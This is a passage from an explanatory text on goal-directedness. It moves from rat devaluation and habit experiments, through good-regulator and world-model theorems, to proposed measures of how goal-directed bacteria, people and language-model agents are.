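A general loss of appetite could also reduce pressing, so some experiments use two actions that earn different foods. Lost appetite would reduce both actions. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which Valentin and colleagues taught people two such actions, then fed them one of the foods until they would eat no more of it. In a test without food, the participants did less of the action that had earned that food.

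The outcome can also become more attractive. In another experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either plain water or salty water while they had no need for salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned salty water pressed more than the others, even though the lever now gave them nothing. They must have learned that their drink was salty before they needed salt.

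### Stored values and computed ones

Reinforcement-learning researchers explain these results by distinguishing two ways of choosing. An animal using model-free control relies on stored values of actions, while one using model-based control works out what each action would lead to. Either method can produce a policy, a rule that gives the animal's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation.

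Suppose that each press yields a pellet with probability 0.2, and that a pellet is worth 5 to the rat. A model-free system keeps a single number Q for pressing. After each press it compares Q with the reward r that it received and moves Q part of the way towards it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where α is a small fraction. One press in five brings a reward of 5 and the rest bring nothing, so Q settles around 0.2 × 5 = 1. A model-based system stores the probability and the pellet's worth separately, and multiplies them when it has to choose. It also gets 1, so during training nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching the rat.

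After the sickness, the pellet is worth −1. The computed value immediately becomes 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, so a model-based rat should stop pressing if doing nothing is worth 0. The stored value is still 1, because it summarises past rewards without recording what they were and changes only when the rat presses again.

This is why the test has to take place without pellets. If the lever still delivered them, the stored value would fall from 1 towards −0.2. With α at 0.1, it would on average reach zero after about 17 presses, and a model-free rat would stop pressing too. The experimenter then couldn't tell whether a rat had foreseen the bad pellets or had only discovered them by pressing. When the lever delivers nothing, the stored value still falls, but in the same way for the sickened rat and the control rat, so it can't explain an early difference between them.

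An early maze experiment by Elliott, which Ormrod describes, lacks this safeguard. Rats running for bran mash, which they loved, ran faster than rats running for sunflower seeds. On the tenth day, Elliott switched the first group to sunflower seeds, and they slowed down. A stored value could explain the slowdown, since the rats were eating the seeds at the end of each run. But the switched rats became even slower than the rats that had always had seeds. Tolman explained this by saying that the switched rats had expected something better.

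Computed values adjust quickly, but they take effort to compute, which is one reason for an animal to store values instead. A model-based system has to consider a branching tree of possible actions and results. With three options at each step, looking five steps ahead involves 3⁵ = 243 sequences. A model-free system only has to look up a few numbers, although Menezes and colleagues note that it needs a great deal of experience to learn good ones. Stored values are therefore most useful when the animal often faces the same choice and the results seldom change.

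### Breaking the link between pressing and food

To test the instrumental criterion, the experimenter leaves the pellets as attractive as before and weakens the link between pressing and getting them. Suppose that in any few seconds a rat has a 0.2 chance of a pellet if it presses and none if it doesn't. The difference that pressing makes is

P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press) = 0.2 − 0 = 0.2

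The experimenter now also delivers free pellets, so that the chance of a pellet is 0.2 whether the rat presses or not. Pellets still follow presses just as often, but the difference between the two chances is now zero, so the rat gains nothing by pressing. According to Dolan and Dayan, an animal under goal-directed control should then press less. In Okasha's version, the experimenter instead makes the food depend on a new action, and the animal has to learn the change.

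This test is less decisive than devaluation because food keeps arriving while the rat is learning. A model-free system that stored values for both waiting and pressing would gradually come to value them equally, and might press less without representing any causal link between pressing and food. Free pellets also keep a rat busy eating, which could itself reduce pressing. An experimenter can control for this by using two levers that earn different foods and giving away only one of the foods. A rat that is merely busy should press both levers less, while one that knows which food each lever earns should mainly neglect the lever whose food is now free.

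Some evidence suggests that the two criteria test related abilities in rats. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, stops rats from responding to either change. The rats keep pressing even when the food has lost its value or when pressing no longer affects whether they get it.

### How actions become habits

Training can have a similar effect in a healthy animal. After moderate practice, rats press less for food that has lost its value, but after long practice they often go on pressing, which psychologists call a habit. Dolan and Dayan report that habits form most readily when a single action produces a single outcome on an interval schedule, in which a press produces food only if enough time has passed since the last reward. Pressing faster then brings hardly any extra food, so the rat has little experience of getting more food by pressing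 more.

The idea that practice replaces foresight is older than the lever experiments. Tolman's contemporaries noticed that a rat at a junction often hesitates and looks back and forth between the paths, as if comparing them. Rats that do this more learn better, and all of them do it less as they come to know the maze. This could just be a search for cues, but researchers have since recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. At choice points, the activity of these cells is consistent with the rat considering places it might go next.

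Brain damage provides better evidence that there are two systems. When experimenters damage the dorsomedial part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, rats form habits unusually early, whereas rats with dorsolateral damage keep responding to the value of the food even after long training. The first kind of damage removes goal-directed control and the second prevents habits, which would be surprising if a habit were only a weaker version of the same process.

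Dolan and Dayan think it likely that both systems operate at the same time and compete for control, so a test result may reflect both. For instance, if control rats pressed ten times a minute and rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed four times, the expected pellet would account for part of the control rats' pressing, and habit might account for some of the rest.

Repeating an action out of habit differs from the persistence that matters here, which is returning to a course towards something the animal wants. When a rat keeps pressing for food it will not eat, the devaluation test shows that the food's present value no longer affects the pressing. An observer who saw only the pressing might mistake it for a sign of a strong goal.

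Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people by the same method. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, which Dolan and Dayan describe, participants with little training responded to devaluation and those with extensive training did not, like the rats. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to turn people's actions into habits through longer training. People do form habits outside the laboratory, so the failures may be due to the method. A few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of driving the same way to work, and people who know they are in an experiment may keep thinking about what each button does.

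### Predictions without a full model

Stored values and full models are two ends of a range. A successor representation, a method from reinforcement learning, lies between them. For each action, it stores how often the agent can expect to be in each later state, counting distant visits for less. To choose, the agent multiplies these predictions by the present worth of each state and adds up the results:

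Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

In this formula, s is the current state, a is an action, M(s, a, s′) is the predicted number of visits to a later state s′, and R(s′) is what that state is worth. In the lever example, M for the pellet is 0.2 and R is 5, so their product is again 1. When R drops to −1, the product immediately becomes −0.2. An animal that evaluates actions this way would therefore pass the devaluation test, just as a model-based one would.

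The difference appears when a choice's outcome, or the value of that outcome, changes before the animal makes the choice again. Suppose the left corridor at a junction leads through room A to a pellet worth 5, and the right corridor leads through room B to a raisin worth 3. In one experiment, the pellet makes the rat ill in its home cage, and the pellet's value falls to −1. In another, the experimenter swaps the exits, then puts the rat directly into each room, so that it finds the raisin beyond A and the pellet beyond B. In both experiments, the rat doesn't return to the junction until the test.

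| Before the test | Stored values choose | Successor representation chooses | Full model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Left (5 against 3) | Left (5 against 3) | Left (5 against 3) |
| The pellet makes the rat ill | Left (5 against 3) | Right (−1 against 3) | Right (−1 against 3) |
| The exits of the rooms swap over | Left (5 against 3) | Left (5 against 3) | Right (3 against 5) |

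The successor representation fails the last test because its prediction for the junction links "left" directly to "pellet", without the separate steps through room A. Learning something new about the room therefore doesn't correct the prediction. A full model stores those steps and can recombine them. The difference is smaller if the agent rehearses old experiences between trials, since rehearsal can gradually update the stored predictions.

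Latent learning does not require a full model either. Menezes and colleagues let simulated agents that used a successor representation explore a maze like Tolman's for 50 trials without reward, then put a reward at the end. Agents that had explored the maze reached the goal faster than agents that had not. Exploration that ended at the future goal also helped more than wandering did, as it had with Karn and Munn's rats, because the predictions stored in a successor representation depend on how the agent was moving when it learned them. The simulations show that latent learning and devaluation together don't prove that an animal can work through a route step by step, though they don't establish that rats learn in this way.

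A successor representation still counts as an internal model in the broad sense. The experiments rule out only the possibility that the animal relies on stored values alone.

### Is the causal criterion too strict?

Dickinson argues that rats meet both of his criteria, but researchers have tested few other animals this way, and Okasha thinks goal-directed action would be fairly uncommon by these criteria. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, and later Peter Carruthers, objected that the instrumental criterion in particular is too strict. Okasha agrees, though he accepts that an animal probably has to be able to learn something before we can credit it with anything like beliefs and desires. He thinks learning how a reward depends on an action is a further ability, which an animal needs for reasoning of the form "if I did this, I would get that". An animal might act on a desire for food and a belief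 about where the food is without being able to reason in that way.

One of his examples is the piping plover, a small bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young. Carolyn Ristau found that the display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves, and she argued that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Her evidence doesn't include a test of whether a plover would learn to do something else if the display began to attract predators to the nest. Dickinson's criterion would require such a test before her explanation could be accepted.

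A defender of the criterion can reply that the animal only has to change what it does when its action stops making a difference, which doesn't require elaborate reasoning about causes. Dropping the requirement would also let in behaviour that nobody wants to count as goal-directed. Suppose a chick runs towards a dish of grain, but stops doing so once the grain has made it ill. It passes the devaluation test, but it may simply be drawn to whatever it associates with good food. An experimenter could check by putting the dish on a track, so that it retreats when the chick approaches and comes closer when the chick backs away. A chick that kept chasing the dish would want the grain, but its running would not depend on whether running got it the grain.

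This reply is convincing if the question is whether an animal chose an action for its effect, but less convincing as a defence of a general test for acting on a representation of a goal. A desert ant may have an inner state that represents its destination and guides its steps, even if evolution fixed the connection between walking and getting there and the ant could never learn a different one. The criterion would exclude the ant because of how it acquired that connection, which is a separate matter from whether it represents a destination.

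Okasha suggests calling behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits that this criterion is vaguer, and thinks that applying it will always take some judgement. The verdict also depends on which simpler explanations people have thought of so far. *Portia*'s detours might have met this standard until someone suggested that the spider could be following horizontal lines. A devaluation test at least specifies in advance what the animal would have to do to fail.

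## Must a system that reliably reaches its goals contain a model?

Testing animals for a model one species at a time is slow. Several theorems are meant to show more generally that a system that succeeds must contain a model, so that one sign of goal-directedness would follow from the other. How much they prove depends on their definitions of success and of a model.

### The good regulator theorem

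The best known of these theorems is by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970). *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* considers a system with several possible states and a regulator that responds to each state with an action. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator may act at random, so the probabilities p(r|s) that it takes action r in state s describe it completely.

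They measured success by how little the outcome varies, using entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so that a mapping h from states to actions describes everything it does.

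One example is a greenhouse with an automatic controller. A quarter of the nights are frosty, half are cool and a quarter are warm. The table gives the morning temperature in degrees.

| Night | Electric heater | Gas heater | Do nothing | Open vents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Cool | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Warm | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

A controller that does nothing leaves the greenhouse at 10, 20 or 30 degrees, and the entropy of the temperature is 1.5 bits. A controller that turns on the heater on frosty nights, does nothing on cool ones and opens the vents on warm ones gets 20 degrees every morning, so the entropy is zero.

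The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead from the same state to different outcomes. Suppose the controller always acts correctly on frosty and warm nights, but on cool nights it chooses at random between doing nothing and opening the vents. A quarter of all mornings are then at 10 degrees and the rest at 20, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Opening the vents less often on cool nights would lower the entropy, so the mixture was not optimal. The second step shows that mixing actions that lead to the same outcome doesn't raise the entropy but is unnecessary. A controller that chooses at random between the two heaters on frosty nights still gets 20 degrees, and it would do just as well if it always used the electric one. This leaves one action for each state, which is to use the electric heater on frosty nights, do nothing on cool nights and open the vents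 on warm nights.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are the states of the system "as seen through a mapping". They concluded that anyone who wants to regulate something well must model it, and that the brain must therefore model its environment.

### What the critics object to

The controller's list of three actions is a very thin model. It leaves out the table of outcomes, so nobody could use it to work out that opening the vents on a frosty night would cool the greenhouse to 0 degrees. The list is only a policy, which a rat that presses a lever entirely out of habit also has. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that a regulator of this kind has a deterministic policy, meaning one that never acts at random.

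They add that the policy could ignore the system altogether. Suppose the controller can also pack the plants in straw, which keeps them at 5 degrees in any weather. Doing this every night gives an entropy of zero, so it is optimal, and the controller needs no thermometer because it takes the same action in every state. The example also shows that low entropy is different from reaching a goal, since a steady 5 degrees counts as no worse than a steady 20, whatever temperature the tomatoes need.

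The title also overstates the result, since it refers to every good regulator and the proof covers only the simplest ones. Conant and Ashby acknowledged in the paper that some optimal regulators are not models, but wrote that all of these are needlessly complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, said the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a piece of mathematics. Conant and Ashby also recognized that their result depended heavily on how they defined a model. After discussing several mathematical senses of "isomorphism", they remarked that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any claim of this sort true.

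Wentworth's repair adds an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information the regulator can pass from its observations to its decisions. For example, suppose the greenhouse controller takes hundreds of readings in the evening but can store only a few numbers, and it isn't told which crop to protect until midnight. It can't store the right action in the evening, because that depends on the crop. It is most useful to store what the readings imply about the weather, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. The controller needs a model here because it has to be ready for more than one goal.

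### Control that cancels a disturbance exactly

The greenhouse controller responds to the weather, but many regulators respond only to errors that have already occurred, which Conant and Ashby considered a primitive method. A centre in a cow's brain makes it produce more heat when its blood cools. But if someone blows icy air past the cow, its brain gets warmer without cooling first, because its skin detects the cold air before the blood temperature drops.

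In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, a theorem from control engineering about regulators that work from errors. Roughly, if a controller brings the error to zero despite a certain kind of disturbance, and would still do so if the properties of the controlled system changed slightly, it must contain a copy of the rule that the disturbance follows.

A heater that gives out heat at the rate K(T* − T), where T* is the dial setting and T is the room temperature, does not meet this standard. If the room loses heat at the rate L(T − T₀), where T₀ is the temperature outside, the two rates balance when

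T = (KT* + LT₀)/(K + L)

With K four times as large as L, the dial at 20 degrees and 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 16. It can never reach 20, because the heater gives out heat only while there is an error. Engineers solve this by adding a quantity x that accumulates the error over time:

dx/dt = T* − T

The heater now also gives out heat in proportion to x. x stops changing only when T equals T*, so the room can settle only at 20 degrees, however cold it is outside, as long as the heater is powerful enough. At that point, the heater's output depends on x alone and equals the heat the room loses.

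The accumulator is the "internal model" here. When the error is zero, its value x obeys dx/dt = 0, the same equation that describes a constant outdoor temperature. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell in a regular wave, an accumulator would not be enough, and the controller would need a part that could oscillate at the same frequency.

This is a better candidate for a model than a list of actions. The value of x corresponds to how fast the room is losing heat, which the thermometer doesn't measure, and it is wrong for a while after someone opens a window. But it is a single number, and the controller needs it only because the principle requires the error to vanish completely. With K 99 times as large as L and no accumulator, the room would settle at 19.8 degrees, which is close enough for most purposes. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that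 this principle and the good regulator theorem both define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems that do not use one. On that view, neither result is evidence that a successful agent needs an internal model.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Artificial life researchers have built many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that covers these systems too, but in their theorem an outside observer attributes the model to the system.

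They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. Each situation combines a state of the agent with a state of its surroundings. For example, suppose a thermostat's owner wants the room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree an hour with the heater on and cools by one degree an hour with it off. The sensor signals "cold" at 19 or below, which turns the heater on, and "warm" at 21 or above, which turns it off. In between, it signals nothing and the heater stays as it is. Starting at 19 degrees, the room warms to 20 and then 21, cools to 20 and then 19, and repeats this cycle indefinitely.

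| Heater | Room now | Room an hour later | Signal | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | None | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Warm | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | None | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Cold | On |

In this cycle, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing, in each state, that the room is in the corresponding range. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 expects 20 or 21 after an hour of heating, and the signal "warm" then rules out 20. The heater switches off, and the thermostat's belief becomes "20 or 21", which is correct but less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues permit this because they allow an agent to forget information. They proved that an observer can construct consistent beliefs in this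 way for every good regulator, assuming separate time steps and no randomness.

The interpretation depends on the observer's choices. An observer who counts any temperature from 18 to 22 as meeting the goal could attribute a vaguer belief to the same thermostat, that the room is from 18 to 21 when the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues say the observer supplies the goal too. They do not think the choices are arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible really exist in the system.

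The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can therefore attribute only one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects one by one, where the attributed beliefs would reflect what the detective really knows. Most systems of interest fall between these two cases.

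Because even a doorstop has a model in this sense, we can't infer anything substantial about a system from its having one. How much the attributed beliefs change with the system's state is more informative. The doorstop is attributed a single belief, the thermostat switches between two, and the detective has a great many. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues don't conclude that engineers must begin by building a model.

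### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher standard for both success and models. Their agent has to pursue many different goals on request, rather than keep one quantity steady. Their model has to predict what each action will do. A model of this kind is one of several things now called a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

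They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions and never acts at random. Its goals are instructions such as "reach the charging station eventually" or "be in the kitchen at the next step". Goals can also combine these instructions in sequence or as alternatives, and the depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent also has a maximum failure rate, δ, which means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

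An experimenter can then discover what the agent's policy implies about the world by offering it a choice of goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of button presses. The experimenter tells it either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. The robot's first movement commits it to one alternative, so a perfect agent will choose the likelier one. The chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. The robot therefore raises its right arm when k is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to its left when k reaches 3. Dividing 3 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.3 for the door's chance of opening. The experimenter can get this estimate from the robot's first movements alone, without watching the door.

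Ten presses measure the probability only roughly, since a door that opened 27 per cent of the time would make the robot switch at the same point. Richens and colleagues proved that for a true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten presses correspond to a depth of 21, because each press adds two steps to the sequence and the arm movement adds one. At that depth, the error for the sticky door is at most about 0.14 if the agent is perfect. With a thousand presses, the limit falls to about 0.014 for a perfect agent and about 0.02 for one that does half as well as the best possible agent. An agent with a high failure rate must therefore still contain an accurate model if it can handle very long goals.

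Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in a thousand presses, the limit with a thousand presses would be about 0.001, as large as the probability itself, so the agent could treat the door as permanently stuck and still meet the standard.

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With the most experienced agents, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for goals of depth 200. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. But these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that an agent trained without one would develop it.

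The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model either, as Richens and colleagues point out. A designer who knew all the probabilities could work out the robot's best first movement for each of the experimenter's questions and store the answers in a long list. The procedure would recover the probabilities from this list, even though the robot never predicted anything. The desert ant, by contrast, does use its home vector, since changing the vector changes where the ant goes. The theorem guarantees that the policy contains information about the world, but it doesn't establish how the information got there or whether any separate part of the agent contains it.

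### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also proved that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose there are two buttons, and the robot's only task is to have the door open at the next step. To choose perfectly, it needs to know which button is more likely to open the door, but not how likely either one is to do so. It would press the left button if the chances were 90 per cent for the left and 20 per cent for the right, but also if they were 2 per cent and 1 per cent. An observer who sees this choice learns that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one, but can't put any limit on either probability.

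The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any probabilities. An agent can therefore make perfect one-step choices without a model that predicts what its actions will do.

### Agents that guess or cannot see

Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent cannot avoid needing a model by acting at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. This method needs the limit because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices reveal nothing about which alternative is likelier. Below the limit, the agent must favour the likelier alternative when the difference is large enough, so an experimenter who knows how often it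 chooses each one can estimate the probabilities. The error in these estimates still shrinks as the goals get deeper, though its guaranteed upper bound is larger than for an agent that never acts at random.

Cifuentes also removed the assumption that the agent can see what state it is in. Even a robot that sees nothing could still have to contain a model of the door. After its first movement, it can do no better than act at random, which will eventually lead it to press the button ten times. Only the first movement takes skill, when the robot still has to choose the likelier alternative. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of what the door really does. If the goals concerned only what the robot observes, a robot that always observed the same thing could be perfect without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to reach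 its goals quickly.

A third extension needs only much simpler goals, each with two alternatives. With the sticky door, a perfect robot would rather bet on three failures in a row (a 34 per cent chance) than on one opening, but would rather bet on one opening than on four failures in a row (a 24 per cent chance). These two choices alone place the probability that the door opens between about 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem therefore applies to more agents, because they no longer have to handle the enormous number of complicated goals in the original statement.

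### From a few detours to many goals

Most detour tests involve a single goal and one or two obstacles, and an agent can reach a destination without a model. In the kind of world that Richens and colleagues describe, an agent that moves at random will, with probability 1, eventually reach any state and visit any list of states in the right order. By their measure, its failure rate for these goals is zero, however long the list, although it has no information about what its actions do. James's frog got out from under its jar in much the same way. The goals that reveal a model are those that require the agent to commit in advance to an estimate of how likely something is.

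Random wandering works poorly when time is short or a wrong turn ends the trial, as it often does in experiments. *Portia*'s choice of walkway is therefore better evidence than the frog's escape. But this is a single choice between two routes. Like the choice between two buttons, it shows only that something in the spider favours the route that works. Testing more spiders makes us more confident that they choose well, but doesn't show what else they could do with the same information. By comparison, the simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the original procedure may need many questions to estimate each one.

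A detour test also differs from these theorems because it keeps the goal fixed and changes the world, while they vary the goal in an unchanged world. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. If two things always change together, an agent may be able to meet every goal without knowing which affects the other, but it may fail once someone interferes with one of them. A detour test that blocks a few paths includes only a very small sample of the changes an agent must adapt to for the 2024 theorem to apply.

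The inference is much stronger for a system that does nearly as well as possible across a wide range of goals, including ones that depend on weighing probabilities over many steps. If the theorems' assumptions hold at least approximately, the system's policy must contain information about how its world responds. An experimenter would still have to intervene on the system's inner states to find out whether it uses that information when it acts. The theorems also take the goal as given, since the experimenter tells the agent what to achieve and infers the model from its choices. They therefore can't be used to identify which goal a system is pursuing when nobody has given it one.

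## Can goal-directedness be measured?

The theorems about world models cover agents that do nearly as well as possible. Most animals and programs fall well short of that, so researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. A measure has to allow for chance, because a system that moves at random will sometimes move towards a given end. It also has to allow for ability, because a system can pursue an end but be bad at reaching it.

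### Scores for persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, scored persistence and plasticity separately. Their persistence score is the share of moves that bring a system closer to its goal, corrected for chance:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would do so. On an open line R is one half, so a system that always moves towards the goal scores 1 and one that does so half the time scores 0. R is different where the surroundings limit movement. At the edge of a dish, a bacterium tends to move towards the food in the middle whether or not the food attracts it, because it can't go any further out.

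To score plasticity, they plotted the length of a system's path against its starting distance from the goal and fitted a straight line. The score is

Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the line. If starting 10 centimetres further away adds 10 centimetres to the path, Q is 1, and if it adds 20 centimetres, Q is 0.5. This is narrower than plasticity in the usual sense. Lee and McShea chose it because on an unbounded line or flat surface even a random walker reaches the goal eventually.

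They first applied the scores to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. These bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random new direction, and their straight runs are longer when the concentration is increasing. Over most of the channel their persistence was about 0.04, so only 52 per cent of their moves went towards the source. Their plasticity was 0.71 when the goal was a line across the channel, and 0.50 when it was a second line nearer the source.

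The second subject was a person who had to find a heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger over the plate along the lines of a grid. Over 40 runs, the person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units. It was highest within about 10 centimetres of the source, where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.18.

Lee and McShea warn against concluding that people are more persistent than bacteria but less plastic, because the two experiments were so different. Measurement details also affect the numbers. The finger had to follow the grid lines, but the starting distance was measured in a straight line, so a source three squares across and four squares up was 5 units away and took at least 7 steps to reach. The bacterial plasticity scores include only cells that reached the goal line while the camera was following them, which may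 have left out some long paths.

The results show that the two scores can differ. Lee and McShea illustrate this by imagining two people. One zigzags, and nearly every step brings him slightly closer to the goal, so he is persistent but takes a very long path. The other mostly drifts in small random steps but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal, so she has low persistence and high plasticity. If the scores are partly independent, it may be impossible to say which of two systems is more goal-directed, because each may be ahead on one score, and a single overall number would hide this.

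The scores are only meant for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and the experimenter has to know what the goal is. They can't be used to decide whether a marble in a bowl is goal-directed, which was Nagel's concern. A marble sinking through thick oil straight to the bottom would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity. But if the experimenter treated gravity as an outside influence, like the edge of the dish, R would be 1 and the formula for persistence would require dividing by zero.

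### How well a goal predicts choices

Another approach starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned this into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They calculate how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given utility function (a score for how desirable each outcome is) than by assuming that it chooses at random.

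In their main example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and turns towards it 90 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

The hypothesis can't be that the mouse always makes the best choice, because a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success a cheese-seeking mouse could have. For each level they use the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal. For a single choice, this policy picks option a with probability

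p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′))

where U(a) is the utility expected from a, and the sum covers all the options. The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always makes the best choice. The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the β that predicts the mouse best:

MEG = max E[ln p(a)] − ln(1/k)

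Here k is the number of options, E is the average over the choices the mouse actually makes, and the maximum is over all values of β. If there are several choices, their contributions add up.

For this mouse, the best β is about 1.1, which gives a 90 per cent probability of turning towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. One that found it 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19, and one that turned at random would score 0.

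Choosing the best β matters. An observer who predicted that our mouse would succeed 99 per cent of the time would do only 0.22 nats better than chance, because the mouse's mistakes would be so surprising. β can also be negative, so a mouse that turned away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign if we want to distinguish avoiding something from pursuing it.

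One test of the measure used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 40 squares. A program has to cross from one corner to another without going over a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As the program was made to act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four also lowered the best policy's score, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

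They also calculated a second score without specifying the goal, by searching for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour. This score stayed high when the target grew, because the program always headed for the nearest target squares and the search could find a utility function that rewarded only those.

A search over possible goals has to be restricted, because any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Someone has to decide which outcomes could count as goals, and leaving out the right one can make the score misleadingly low.

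The formula doesn't exclude the marble either. If we treat the direction it rolls as a choice and reaching the bottom as the goal, the marble scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. On Dennett's view this is acceptable, since the goal predicts which way the marble will roll. But we can predict that just as well from gravity, and the score compares predictions based on the goal only with chance.

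### Ability and willingness

A mouse with a blocked nose would turn the correct way only half the time and score 0, however much it wanted the cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise argues that consistent failure by a language model may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given. They first test the separate skills that a task requires, estimate how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compare this with how well it really does:

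GD = (actual − random)/(best with its abilities − random)

Each term is an average result on the task. If our mouse's nose points it the right way only 90 per cent of the time, turning the right way 90 per cent of the time gives a GD of (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose always points it the right way, the same behaviour gives a GD of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Its MEG is 0.37 in both cases.

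Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent. In one task, a model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 17. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it average 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then the 1.2 centimetres it gained over random choice divided by the 1.8 it could have gained, or about 0.67.

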